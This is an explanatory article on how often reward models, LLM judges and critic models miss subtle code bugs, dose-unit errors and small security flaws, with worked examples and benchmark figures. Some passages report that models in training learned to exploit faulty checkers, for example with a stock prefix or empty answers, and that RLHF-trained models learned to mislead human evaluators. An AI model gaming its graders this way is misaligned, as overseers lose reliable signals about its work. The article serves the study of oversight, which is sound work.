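# Subtle code bugs, wrong numbers and small security flaws that AI graders miss

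## What is an AI grader, what is a subtle error, and how is a catch rate measured?

An AI grader is a model that evaluates another model's output. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce more answers and code than people have time to check, so the companies that build them leave much of the checking to other models. A grader's verdict can shape what a model learns in training and determine whether a code change reaches an engineer with a warning.

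Some serious mistakes in this output involve very little text, such as a loop that stops one item early or a dose with the wrong unit. To measure how often graders catch them, researchers usually plant mistakes in correct answers and count how many the grader reports.

### Reward models, LLM judges and critic models

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The most common design is the Bradley-Terry reward model, which, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, predicts how probable it is that a text resembles the preferred texts in those comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that people prefer A is

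P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training stage that helps turn a raw language model into an assistant. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score well. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several drafts. The reward model gives a score without reasons. If adding a bug to a program doesn't change its score, training can't steer the model away from that bug.

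An LLM judge is a language model instructed to evaluate answers. Its prompt contains the task and the answer, sometimes with a grading guide or a reference answer (a known correct answer for comparison). Its verdict is a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. Benchmarks use judges wherever no program can mark the answer, and judges now supply training rewards as well. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) examines a training method that samples a group of responses to one query, has a judge score each of them, and learns from the differences in score. The method learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same score. If a judge gives a buggy program and a correct one the same score, the method can't learn from the difference between them.

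A critic model writes comments on an answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one built at OpenAI. It takes a question and an answer and returns a critique, which quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong in each. The team trained it much as OpenAI trains its chatbots. Contractors rated sample critiques, a reward model learned to predict those ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques with high predicted ratings. The critic's comments therefore partly reflect what the reward model rates highly, but they are far more useful to a person than a reward model's score, because the person can check the quoted lines.

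AI graders are used in everyday code review. To change a shared code base, a programmer opens a pull request, which shows a diff (the lines added and removed) for someone to review before the change goes in. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that search a pull request for bugs in parallel, try to confirm what they find, and rank the findings by severity. Anthropic runs the system on nearly all its own pull requests, and the share that receives substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. One of its findings was that a one-line change, of a kind that normally gets quick approval, would have broken a service's authentication. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's equivalent handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day in October 2025, and that programmers changed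 their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

### Four kinds of subtle error

A subtle error is a small change to a correct answer that makes it wrong or dangerous but leaves it looking right. The experiments on AI graders mainly cover four kinds.

| Kind | Correct version | Version with the error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one bug | `sum(range(1, n + 1))` | `sum(range(1, n))` | The sum of 1 to n leaves out n, because Python's `range` stops just before its end value |
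| Unsafe default | `def fetch(url, verify=True)` | `def fetch(url, verify=False)` | Anyone who calls the function without touching the setting accepts forged security certificates |
| Wrong number, unit or dose | Potassium chloride, 40 mEq | Potassium chloride, 40 mg | The patient gets about one seventy-fifth of the intended dose |
| Small security flaw | `"INSERT INTO STUDENTS VALUES (?, ?)"`, with the values passed separately | `"INSERT INTO STUDENTS VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")"` | Text that a stranger types into the name field can run as a database command |

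The unit in the third row is the milliequivalent, a measure of electrical charge that doctors use for dissolved salts. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted this same kind of unit swap, as well as tenfold dose errors, in the records of medical AI agents. The database flaw is called SQL injection. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that the assistant they studied often inserted the user's text into the command this way.

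These kinds of error differ in how easily an ordinary test exposes them. Running the faulty sum with n = 3 gives 3 instead of 6. But the function that skips certificate checks still fetches legitimate pages correctly, and the database code still stores ordinary names. Both work properly until someone attacks them, so a grader that relies on whether the code seems to work will find no sign of either flaw.

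### A path check with one missing character

One programming task from Perry and colleagues shows how small a security flaw can be. The task asks for a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file, but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. A natural answer looks like this:

```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
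        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full)
```

The function correctly opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses `/etc/passwd`. It also refuses `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, a well-known trick in which the two dots mean "go up one level". `abspath` simplifies that path to `/etc/passwd` before the comparison, so it fails the check.

Suppose the same machine also has a directory named `/safedir-private`. The path `/safedir-private/keys.txt` is outside the permitted directory, but the file opens because the function compares only the first eight characters, which are `/safedir`. Adding a slash, so that the test reads `startswith("/safedir/")`, closes this hole because the ninth character must then be a slash, and in the private path it is a hyphen.

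The slash doesn't protect against symbolic links. A symbolic link is an entry in one directory that points to somewhere else on the disk. If `/safedir/link` points to `/etc`, then `/safedir/link/passwd` begins with `/safedir/`, but opening it opens `/etc/passwd`. The function `abspath` tidies the text of a path without looking at the disk, so it leaves the link in place. The related function `realpath` follows links to their destination, so checking that its result begins with `/safedir/` stops this attack too, unless someone swaps in a link after the check and before the program opens the file.

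Perry and colleagues gave the task to 47 people, 33 of whom had an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI code model. Only 12% of those with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without. The percentages are rough because only four people in each group wrote a secure solution, but participants with the assistant were also significantly more likely to mishandle symbolic links. The assistant's code often checked whether the path began with `/safedir` without simplifying the path first, so even the two-dot trick would work. One participant asked for a function that opens a file, added an instruction not to open files outside `/safedir`, received a version that checked only the prefix, and submitted it.

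Two years later McAleese and colleagues used the same task to illustrate their critic. A ChatGPT model had used `startswith()` on an absolute path, and the critic's comment identified both weaknesses, similar directory names and symbolic links. It recommended `os.path.commonpath` or something more robust. Both weaknesses are real, but `commonpath` fixes only the first. It compares paths folder by folder, which keeps out `/safedir-private`, but like `abspath` it works only on the text of the path, so the link still gets through unless the programmer resolves links beforehand.

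Grading guides can also omit errors this small. Perry and colleagues counted a solution as partially secure if it stopped attacks using either `..` in paths or symbolic links but not both, and as insecure if it stopped neither. A program that calls `realpath` and then checks for `/safedir` without the trailing slash stops both attacks named in the criteria but still opens the private directory.

### Catch rate, false alarms and paired discrimination

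The catch rate is the share of faulty answers in which the grader reports the fault. Statisticians call it recall or sensitivity. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the grader reports as faulty. A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a grader can reach 100% by flagging every answer.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested judges on 400 runs of a simulated customer-support agent, 100 of them correct and 300 with one inserted fault each. A judge built on a small model with eight billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400, giving it a catch rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 100%. Its F1, a popular summary score that combines the catch rate with the share of warnings that are right, was still a respectable-looking 0.85 because three quarters of the runs were faulty.

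Paired discrimination removes this illusion. The experimenter keeps both versions of each answer, the correct original and the copy with the inserted error, and shows them to the grader separately. Paired discrimination is the flag rate on the faulty versions minus the flag rate on their correct twins. Ghafouri writes it as

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

where n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ counts the pairs in which the grader flags only the faulty version, and b₀₁ those in which it flags only the correct one. Suppose that in 100 pairs a grader flags only the faulty version 45 times, only the correct version 10 times, and both versions 15 times. Its catch rate is 60%, its false alarm rate 25%, and Δ is 0.35. The 15 pairs in which it flagged both cancel out. A grader that flags everything flags both versions of every pair, so its Δ is zero, and the small judge in Mohammadi's test scored −0.01. A perfect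 grader scores 1.

Subtracting the false alarm rate on an unrelated set of correct answers can mislead, because graders are more suspicious of some subjects than of others. In one of Mohammadi's conditions, a larger judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of 50 correct runs in which the agent had passed the case to a human for reasons such as an expired return window. Four of the six fault types left every character of the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. Its catch rates on those four types still ranged from 34% to 76%, depending largely on which kinds of case contained the faults, while paired discrimination was zero on all four.

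A grader can also flag a faulty run but misidentify the fault. When Mohammadi showed the larger judge every step and told it to check each one, it flagged 257 of the 300 faulty runs but put 74 of the 257 faults in the wrong category. Some of those labels were defensible, because the categories overlap. Counting every flagged faulty run gives a higher catch rate than counting only those where the grader names the right fault, so the two rates are not directly comparable. McAleese and colleagues observed that when a critic model makes more claims, it is more likely to identify the real bug but also more likely to invent one.

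Reward models give scores instead of flagging errors, so they need a slightly different test. Researchers usually give the model both versions and count how often the correct one scores higher. Guessing gets 50%, which corresponds to a paired discrimination of zero. The same holds for a judge that has to choose between two answers.

### How many warnings are real

The chance that a warning is right depends on how common errors are as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% checks 10,000 answers, of which 1% are faulty. It flags 90 of the 100 faulty answers and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so 90 of its 585 warnings, or about 15%, are real. If p is the share of faulty answers, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of warnings that are real is cp / (cp + f(1 − p)).

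| Share of answers that are faulty | Real warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 50 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 200 |

When errors are rare, raising the catch rate barely increases the share of warnings that are real. If 1% of items are faulty, and a grader catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the sound ones, 15% of its warnings are real. Raising the catch rate to 100% lifts that share to 17%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% lifts it to 48%. Warnings from measured graders are also less reliable when errors are rarer. The strongest judge in Ghafouri's medical study would be right in 25% of its warnings if 1% of cases were faulty, and in 63% if 5% were.

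Experiments with few correct answers can't measure this figure precisely. The step-checking judge in Mohammadi's test raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of cases were faulty, only 55% of the judge's warnings would be real.

How much a false alarm matters depends on who receives it. Trębacz and colleagues judge a deployed reviewer's comment by its expected value. This is the chance that the comment is correct times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of having a person check it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. If 15% of comments are correct, as in the first row of the table, a real finding would have to prevent more than five times the harm of a false alarm, even before counting the time spent checking. OpenAI therefore tuned its deployed reviewer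 to raise fewer false alarms and accepted that it would miss somewhat more mistakes. In training, the company instead lets its automatic checks be over-sensitive to catch as many mistakes as possible. This has a limit, because a check that flags every answer gives them all the same reward.

Companies' own figures seldom fit these definitions. For example, Anthropic states that engineers mark less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. This figure counts every undisputed finding as correct, and it measures neither the false alarm rate on correct code nor how many bugs the reviewer missed.

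### Why researchers insert errors

Computing a catch rate requires knowing where the errors are, and nobody knows that for real output. People can label the errors, but they miss subtle ones too, so the experiment ends up testing the labellers as well as the grader. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inserting the error themselves. They make one change to an answer known to be correct, so they know where the error is and what it is, and the unchanged original serves as the twin.

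The method comes from mutation testing, a technique for judging software tests. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed it in 1978, and Richard Hamlet had a similar idea at about the same time. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and runs the program's tests on every copy. The faulty copies are called mutants, and the rules that produce them are called mutation operators. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) used four families of rule: replace a whole-number constant with 0, 1, −1 or a number one higher or lower; swap an operator for another of the same class; reverse a condition; delete a statement. The first family produces many off-by-one bugs. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests can tell apart from the original program, so the method has always included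 a comparison with the original. Paired discrimination restores that comparison for graders, which may also reject the original, unlike a well-kept set of tests.

Mutation testing researchers have also long studied whether artificial faults behave like real ones. Andrews and colleagues compared how well thousands of randomly assembled test sets detected different kinds of fault in eight C programs. Machine-made mutants were about as hard to detect as real faults, while faults that experienced engineers had planted by hand, intending them to be realistic, were harder. All the real faults in that study came from a single program, written for the European Space Agency. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used a broader sample of 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For 73% of them, tests that detected common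 mutants also tended to detect the real fault. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger mutation operators, and 17% had no counterpart among mutants.

AI graders face the same gap between planted and natural errors, and either kind can be harder to catch. The bugs that contractors hid in code for McAleese and colleagues were harder for people to spot, and on average more severe, than bugs that earlier reviewers had found in ChatGPT's own answers. In Mohammadi's support desk, the planted faults were easier to catch. When he let a language model run the desk instead of a script, every fault that his rule-based checks could identify was of one type, stopping too early. The step-checking judge flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops but only 6 of the 13 natural ones. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that read like a finished case, which the planted versions never did. Thirteen cases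 is a small sample, but it is reason enough not to treat a catch rate on planted errors as a minimum or maximum for the rate on natural ones. Collections of natural errors are also biased, because they contain only errors that somebody has already noticed.

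## Do reward models notice when one word or one line is wrong?

A reward model is the easiest AI grader to test on small errors, because the experimenter only has to check whether a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. In 2024, even the top-ranked reward model scored the wrong answer higher more than half the time when that answer was longer or better formatted. The leading model now ranks more than 90% of pairs correctly on the same test. Results on code vary much more. Some reward models that catch nearly every bug in short textbook functions do no better than guessing on security flaws.

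### The pairwise loss and the accuracy score

Each training pair consists of a chosen answer y_c, which a person or another model marked as better, and a rejected answer y_r to the same prompt x. If R(x, y) is the score of an answer, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

The term inside the logarithm is the model's Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer the chosen answer, so the loss is small when that probability is high. If the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if the rejected answer does. Training lowers the average loss over many thousands of pairs.

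The loss gradient on each score in a pair has magnitude 1 − σ(d), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the other's. The magnitude is 0.5 when the scores are tied and 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by two points, so training concentrates on pairs the model can't yet separate. The loss allows a reward model to learn to distinguish an answer from a nearly identical faulty one, provided the training data contain such pairs.

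In testing, accuracy is the share of pairs with R(x, y_c) > R(x, y_r), so a correct answer that scores 0.01 higher counts as much as one that scores 5 higher. The margin matters a good deal in training, where a difference of 0.01 is easily lost among the other things that affect the score.

### One wrong word in RM-Bench

Earlier tests of reward models often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could pass by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o for nearly all the better and worse answers, and built the pairs differently in each of four domains.

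| Domain | Prompts | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | A factual answer that people checked | The same answer after GPT-4o inserted factual errors |
| Code | 228 | A program that passes its unit tests | Another program for the same task that fails them |
| Maths | 529 | A solution with the right result | Another solution with a wrong result |
| Safety | 441 | A refusal of a harmful request, or help with a harmless one that sounds alarming | Help with the harmful request, or a refusal of the harmless one |

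Unit tests are short automatic checks that run a program on known inputs. Only the chat domain uses inserted errors, and people confirmed that each error was there.

In one example from the paper, changing a single word made a correct answer wrong but barely changed its score. The correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, in which the cat is both alive and dead until someone observes it. The wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon involving linked particles. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A third version kept the error but added seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and it scored 4.66, an increase 19 times as large as the drop caused by the error.

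Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores give a 50.2% chance that people prefer the correct answer to its twin and a 54.5% chance that they prefer the longer wrong answer to the correct one. The accuracy rule counts the first comparison as a success. This is one hand-picked example, but the benchmark tests the same weakness systematically. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The benchmark compares each correct version with each wrong version, for nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the richer style in the easy comparisons, the styles match in the normal ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the hard ones.

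The top-ranked model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. The normal score best indicates whether it noticed the error, although the answers being compared weren't perfectly matched in length. In chat, the detailed wrong answers averaged 406 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) and the detailed correct ones 351, so a preference for longer answers would still favour the wrong ones. Averaged over styles, the model scored 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code.

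### Broken programs are not always small edits

The top 20 reward models in RM-Bench had average accuracies between 49.6% and 59.4% on code. On the hard comparisons for code, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Training against this model would therefore tend to favour a nicely formatted broken program over a plain working one.

Liu, Yao and colleagues sampled several programs from GPT-4o for each task and kept one that passed the tests and one that failed. The two programs can differ in algorithm, variable names and comments, and the fault can be anything from one wrong character to a misunderstood task. These figures therefore don't measure how well reward models spot a one-line bug. Inserting a single bug into a working program would test that, because everything else would stay the same. Comparing separate samples is closer to real use,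 where a reward model has to rank drafts that differ in many ways, but a low score could come from any of those differences.

Formatting alone doesn't explain the low code scores. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model built on a nine-billion-parameter Google model. On code, it scored 71.1% on easy comparisons, 51.8% on normal ones and 29.2% on hard ones. Even on the normal comparisons, where the styles match, it could barely tell working programs from broken ones. They then reweighted the training pairs to weaken the preference for rich style. In the only run with reported figures for these domains, accuracy rose by 24.5 points on hard chat comparisons and by 0.9 points on hard code comparisons.

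### Themis, a benchmark with real code changes

For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) assembled about 8,900 pairs of code samples in eight programming languages. Each pair tests one of five qualities: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. Some pairs come from about a dozen older datasets. Others come from GitHub, and these resemble real subtle errors more closely than anything in RM-Bench. The team looked for GitHub changes that affected a single file, had been merged and not later undone, and had a single purpose, as agreed by several language models. The code before the change is the rejected answer, and the code after it is the chosen one. A language model then wrote an instruction that the code could answer. The changes can be longer than one line, but the two versions share most of their text.

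The team tested 45 existing reward models and its own. A few of them show the pattern. All figures are the percentage of pairs the model ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Bugs inserted by hand | Bug fixes from GitHub | Nearly correct programs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 97.9 | 43.2 | 64.9 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 98.4 | 63.5 | 81.1 | 55.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 77.5 | 37.8 | 75.0 |
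| Athene-RM-70B | 98.9 | 79.9 | 56.8 | 78.3 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 90.6 | 78.8 | 46.0 | 87.7 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 99.8 | 93.2 | 89.2 | 94.6 |

The first column covers 628 short functions from HumanEvalPack, a set of programming exercises with bugs planted by people. Reward models now rank almost all of these correctly, including models that did badly on RM-Bench, which took its coding tasks from the same collection. InternLM2-20B-Reward averaged 56.7% on RM-Bench's code but scored 97.9% here. One likely reason is that the correct and buggy versions differ only in the bug, so nothing else affects the score. Another is that the exercises are old and public, so the correct solutions may have been in the models' training data. Paul and colleagues consider this set too saturated to be a useful measure. The best existing model scores only about 80% on bug fixes from real projects.

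#### Security and partial correctness

Paul and colleagues describe existing reward models as largely unusable for scoring qualities such as security and efficiency, and often purely random. Their own security results are better than that description suggests. The median accuracy of the 45 existing models is 64%, twelve reach 70%, and the best, Athene-RM-70B, gets 78.3%. Eight models, including two that specialise in code, are near random, with scores between 48% and 58%. The lowest scores, down to 14.5%, come from models that write their grade as text. Such grades are coarse and often tie, which probably explains how a model can score so far below guessing. In every pair, one side contains a weakness that a programmer thought worth fixing, and even the best existing model fails on more than a fifth of the pairs.

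The "nearly correct" column uses programs that pass most of their tests but not all of them. These are about the closest the benchmark gets to an off-by-one bug that only shows at the edge of the input range. Most existing models did poorly, and several scored far below half. UltraRM-13B ranked only 16% of the pairs correctly, against 89% for the bugs inserted by hand. But there are only 37 pairs, all in Python. The Skywork model's 37.8% is 14 pairs out of 37, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 54%. The result is good evidence that these pairs are harder than the textbook bugs, but there are too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

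#### What the Themis models achieve

Paul and colleagues trained their own reward models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, first on more than 110,000 general pairs and then on more than 350,000 pairs of code. They added two terms to the pairwise loss, one that keeps the model able to write the chosen answer and one that discourages extreme scores. Most training examples named the quality to judge, such as security.

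The largest model averages 91.8% across the benchmark and 94.6% on security. The smallest reaches 87.7% on security, nine points above an existing model more than a hundred times its size. The gain comes mostly from the training pairs. An eight-billion-parameter version scored 93.3% on security after the full training but 75.6% after training on correctness pairs alone, about the same as the better existing models. Leaving out the instruction that names the quality lowered its score by only about one and a half points.

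These models have an advantage on the test because the same method supplied many of the training and test pairs. The team kept the projects separate and used older changes for training, but the two sets could still be similar in style. Outside datasets give a partial check. The largest model scored 96% on 173 security pairs from one such dataset, so its skill at security seems to carry over. But its readability score dropped from 90% on GitHub changes to 59% on 128 pairs from an outside dataset.

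The gap remains for other small models in later work. *RM-OPD* (2026) lists several seven-billion-parameter reward models that write out their judgement before choosing, with scores from about 60% to 79% on the Themis benchmark.

### The best scores now

Reward models now score close to the maximum on RM-Bench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained a series of reward models with the plain pairwise loss. The best, with eight billion parameters, scores 97.6% on easy comparisons, 96.9% on normal ones and 93.5% on hard ones, an average of 96.0%. The score on hard comparisons has doubled since 2024 without any change to the loss, so the old failures weren't an inherent limit of reward models. Better labels probably helped. Annotators comparing programs had a language model run the code instead of judging it by eye, and the team repeatedly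 looked for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong.

The improvement depends on the base model as well as the data. With the same method and number of parameters, a version built on a Llama model averages 92.8% on RM-Bench, while one built on a Qwen model averages 82.6%. The Themis comparison includes only the Qwen versions, so the Llama versions' high RM-Bench scores can't be taken as evidence that they judge security well.

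Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote *RewardBench 2*, a harder test, to replace a benchmark on which reward models had begun to bunch near the top. A model has to pick the best of several answers, some of them highly similar. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a language model a written procedure for evaluating answers, reports a score of 85.0% with a 27-billion-parameter model and 82.9% with a 122-billion-parameter one. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 84.1% in the same comparison, which leaves out the version trained on all 40 million pairs.

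Liu, Zeng and colleagues warn against reading too much into a single benchmark. They compared 31 reward models and found that those scoring above 90% on the original RewardBench did not consistently do better on seven newer tests than those scoring about 80%.

### What selection leaves behind

Developers use graders to filter answers, and if a grader misses mainly subtle errors, those errors make up a larger share of the ones that remain. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct, 200 have obvious errors and 100 have subtle ones. If the grader accepts 95% of the correct answers, 2% of those with obvious errors and 50% of those with subtle ones, then 50 of the 54 wrong answers it accepts have subtle errors.

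| Kind of answer | Written | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 665 |
| Obvious error | 200 | 4 |
| Subtle error | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 719 |

The filter works well by the usual measure, cutting the share of faulty answers from 30% to 7.5%. But subtle errors make up about 93% of the errors it accepts, up from a third of all errors before filtering. The odds that an error is subtle grow 25-fold, which is the ratio of the acceptance rates for subtle errors (50%) and obvious ones (2%). Rejecting even more of the obvious errors would raise the subtle share further.

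This makes later checks less effective. Suppose human reviewers find 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. They would find 210 of the 300 errors (70%) in the original answers, but only about 19 of the 54 (34%) in the accepted answers, because nearly all the obvious errors are already gone.

In this example, subtle errors fall from 10% of the answers written to 7% of those accepted. But if the grader accepted more than about 74% of the subtle errors, their share of accepted answers would rise above 10%, because the grader also rejects so many obvious errors.

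Having a reward model pick the best of many drafts doesn't solve the problem either. If the model always ranks obvious errors last but gives correct and subtly wrong answers the same range of scores, its pick will be subtly wrong about one time in eight, however many drafts it ranks. Accuracy on pairs is also a poor guide to how well a model picks from many drafts. Paul and colleagues had reward models rank 40 programs per task and measured how well they placed fully correct ones in the top ten. Athene-RM-70B, the best existing model on their pairs, scored 25% to 29%. CodeScaler-8B, a smaller model for code that was slightly worse on the pairs, scored about 95%.

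### How the same misses act in training

In reinforcement learning, the grader's decision becomes the reward, and the effect of its misses depends on whether they are random. If each accepted answer among the same 1,000 earns a reward of 1 and each rejected one earns 0, the average reward is 0.72. Training that compares answers within a group encourages those above the average and discourages those below it. If the grader accepts each subtle error with a 50% chance, subtle errors earn 0.50 on average, while correct answers earn 0.95. Training therefore discourages subtle errors, though less strongly than obvious ones, which earn 0.02.

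Now suppose half of the subtle errors are wrong totals, which the grader always catches, and the other half are unsafe defaults, which it never catches. Its catch rate is still 50%. But unsafe defaults now score 1.0, which is more than the correct answers get, so training encourages them. Two graders with the same catch rate can therefore have opposite effects on a particular bug.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a faulty grader by the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of correct answers it rejects. They use these rates to correct the training signal, and report better results with both artificial and real grader errors. The grader in the example above accepts 54 of 300 wrong answers, or 18%, but that overall rate doesn't show that it accepts 2% of the obvious errors and 50% of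 the subtle ones.

### Evidence from trained models

RM-Bench includes a small test of whether a better reward model produces a better assistant. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of four reward models with the performance of language models trained on them in maths, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55, against 0.21 for the original RewardBench. They call this strong in the abstract, but with four reward models and a p-value of 0.07 it is weak evidence. Malik and colleagues report a high correlation for RewardBench 2, both when a reward model picks among drafts and when it supplies rewards in training. Neither result shows which kinds of error the trained models make.

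A more accurate reward model can also train a worse language model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained language models using four-billion-parameter reward models that write out their judgements, and tracked the language models' quality with a separate rating. With a specially trained reward model that reasoned before judging, the rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. At the same point in training, the language model trained with the off-the-shelf version of that reward model was rated 542.

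The largest body of evidence concerns automatic checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model in training can learn to trigger the error. Models tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final maths score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Errors that a model could learn to trigger did far more damage. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

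The most dramatic failures in the survey are weak evidence about subtle errors, because the models found cruder tricks. One model learned to begin nearly every output with "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted, and others learned to submit empty answers. These tricks are easier to repeat than an off-by-one bug, which has to be adapted to each new program.

One study in the survey comes closer to the question of small bugs. It trained a model on programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs through. The training reward rose by 8.4 points more, but accuracy on separate, stricter tests was essentially unaffected, and the model didn't learn to exploit the gaps over 800 training steps. Another experiment replaced correct reference answers with the model's own plausible mistakes, and average maths accuracy fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points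 when all of them were.

Two other results suggest that wrong answers can get harder to catch as models improve. In one study, which involved no training, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. In another, researchers trained a model on medical questions, using a weak judge that gave credit for meeting items on a checklist. During training, the share of newly credited items that the model hadn't really met grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that training adds errors the grader misses, but it comes from one study and counts all undeserved credit, not just subtle errors. The evidence in the survey as a whole is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

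Human graders face the same problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared evaluators' verdicts with known correct answers before and after models had ordinary training on human feedback. The models learned to convince people of wrong answers, even though the researchers hadn't instructed them to deceive, trained them on malicious behaviour or given them rewards that were easy to cheat, as earlier researchers had. The study doesn't test whether training also makes a one-line bug more likely to get past a reward model.

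## What did critic models catch when people hid bugs in code?

For a 2024 study, OpenAI paid programmers to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT, then compared how many of the bugs paid reviewers and critic models could find. The models found substantially more than the reviewers, but they also invented more faults. Critic models trained without the hidden bugs did much worse. The catch rates are hard to apply to ordinary code because OpenAI asked the programmers for bugs that a critic would sometimes miss.

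### Planted flaws in summaries

The method began with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to critique summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. Each summary covered one aspect of a story or article. Labellers who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone.

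Some of those extra flaws could have been false criticisms that the labellers accepted. To check, the team had labellers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Other labellers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help, each give or take about five points. The help barely affected accuracy, as the people who planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

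The models were better at recognising that a summary was flawed than at naming the flaw, and Saunders and colleagues saw no clear sign that this gap closed in larger models.

### How the bugs got into the code

McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code and replaced imitation with RLHF. Their critic, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family. The team started with real questions to ChatGPT and its answers, and kept those in which at least half the lines were Python. Most of the training data then went through these steps:

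1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to add one or more subtle bugs.
2. The contractor describes each bug as if they had just caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor runs a critic on the altered code and checks that it misses each bug in at least one of three samples.
4. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. They rate each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it names the inserted bug, whether it invents a problem, and how good it is overall.
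5. The team trains a reward model on the overall rankings, then trains the critic against it.

The team updated the critic in step 3 twice, so many of the bugs are ones that ChatGPT sometimes missed, and many others are ones that an early CriticGPT sometimes missed. Nobody strictly enforced the one-in-three rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find.

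Planting a bug makes critiques much easier to judge. Without a known bug, a rater may be unable to tell whether an obscure claim is true, and may not notice that a critique missed something important. Many ordinary answers also contain no serious bug, so they give a critic little to find. Contractors agreed with each other far more often on whether a critique named a known bug than on any other question.

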